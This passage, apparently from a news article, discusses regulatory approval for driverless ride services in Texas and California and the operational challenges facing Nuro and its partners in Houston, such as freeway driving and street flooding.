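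Permission is easier to get in Texas, although a 2025 law added a state authorisation requirement for driverless services. The CPUC has been slow to approve first paid driverless services, so the partners could quite possibly collect their first driverless fares in Houston, even if they open to the public in the Bay Area first.

The cars in Houston still had safety operators in November, however. The city is spread out and depends heavily on freeways, and Nuro's Bay Area tests will give the company no driverless experience at freeway speed. Unless Nuro gains that experience elsewhere by the summer, a mid-2027 service in Houston will probably have to stay within a few neighbourhoods or keep its operators. Summer storms there can also flood a street within minutes, a hazard that has already led Waymo to issue a recall.
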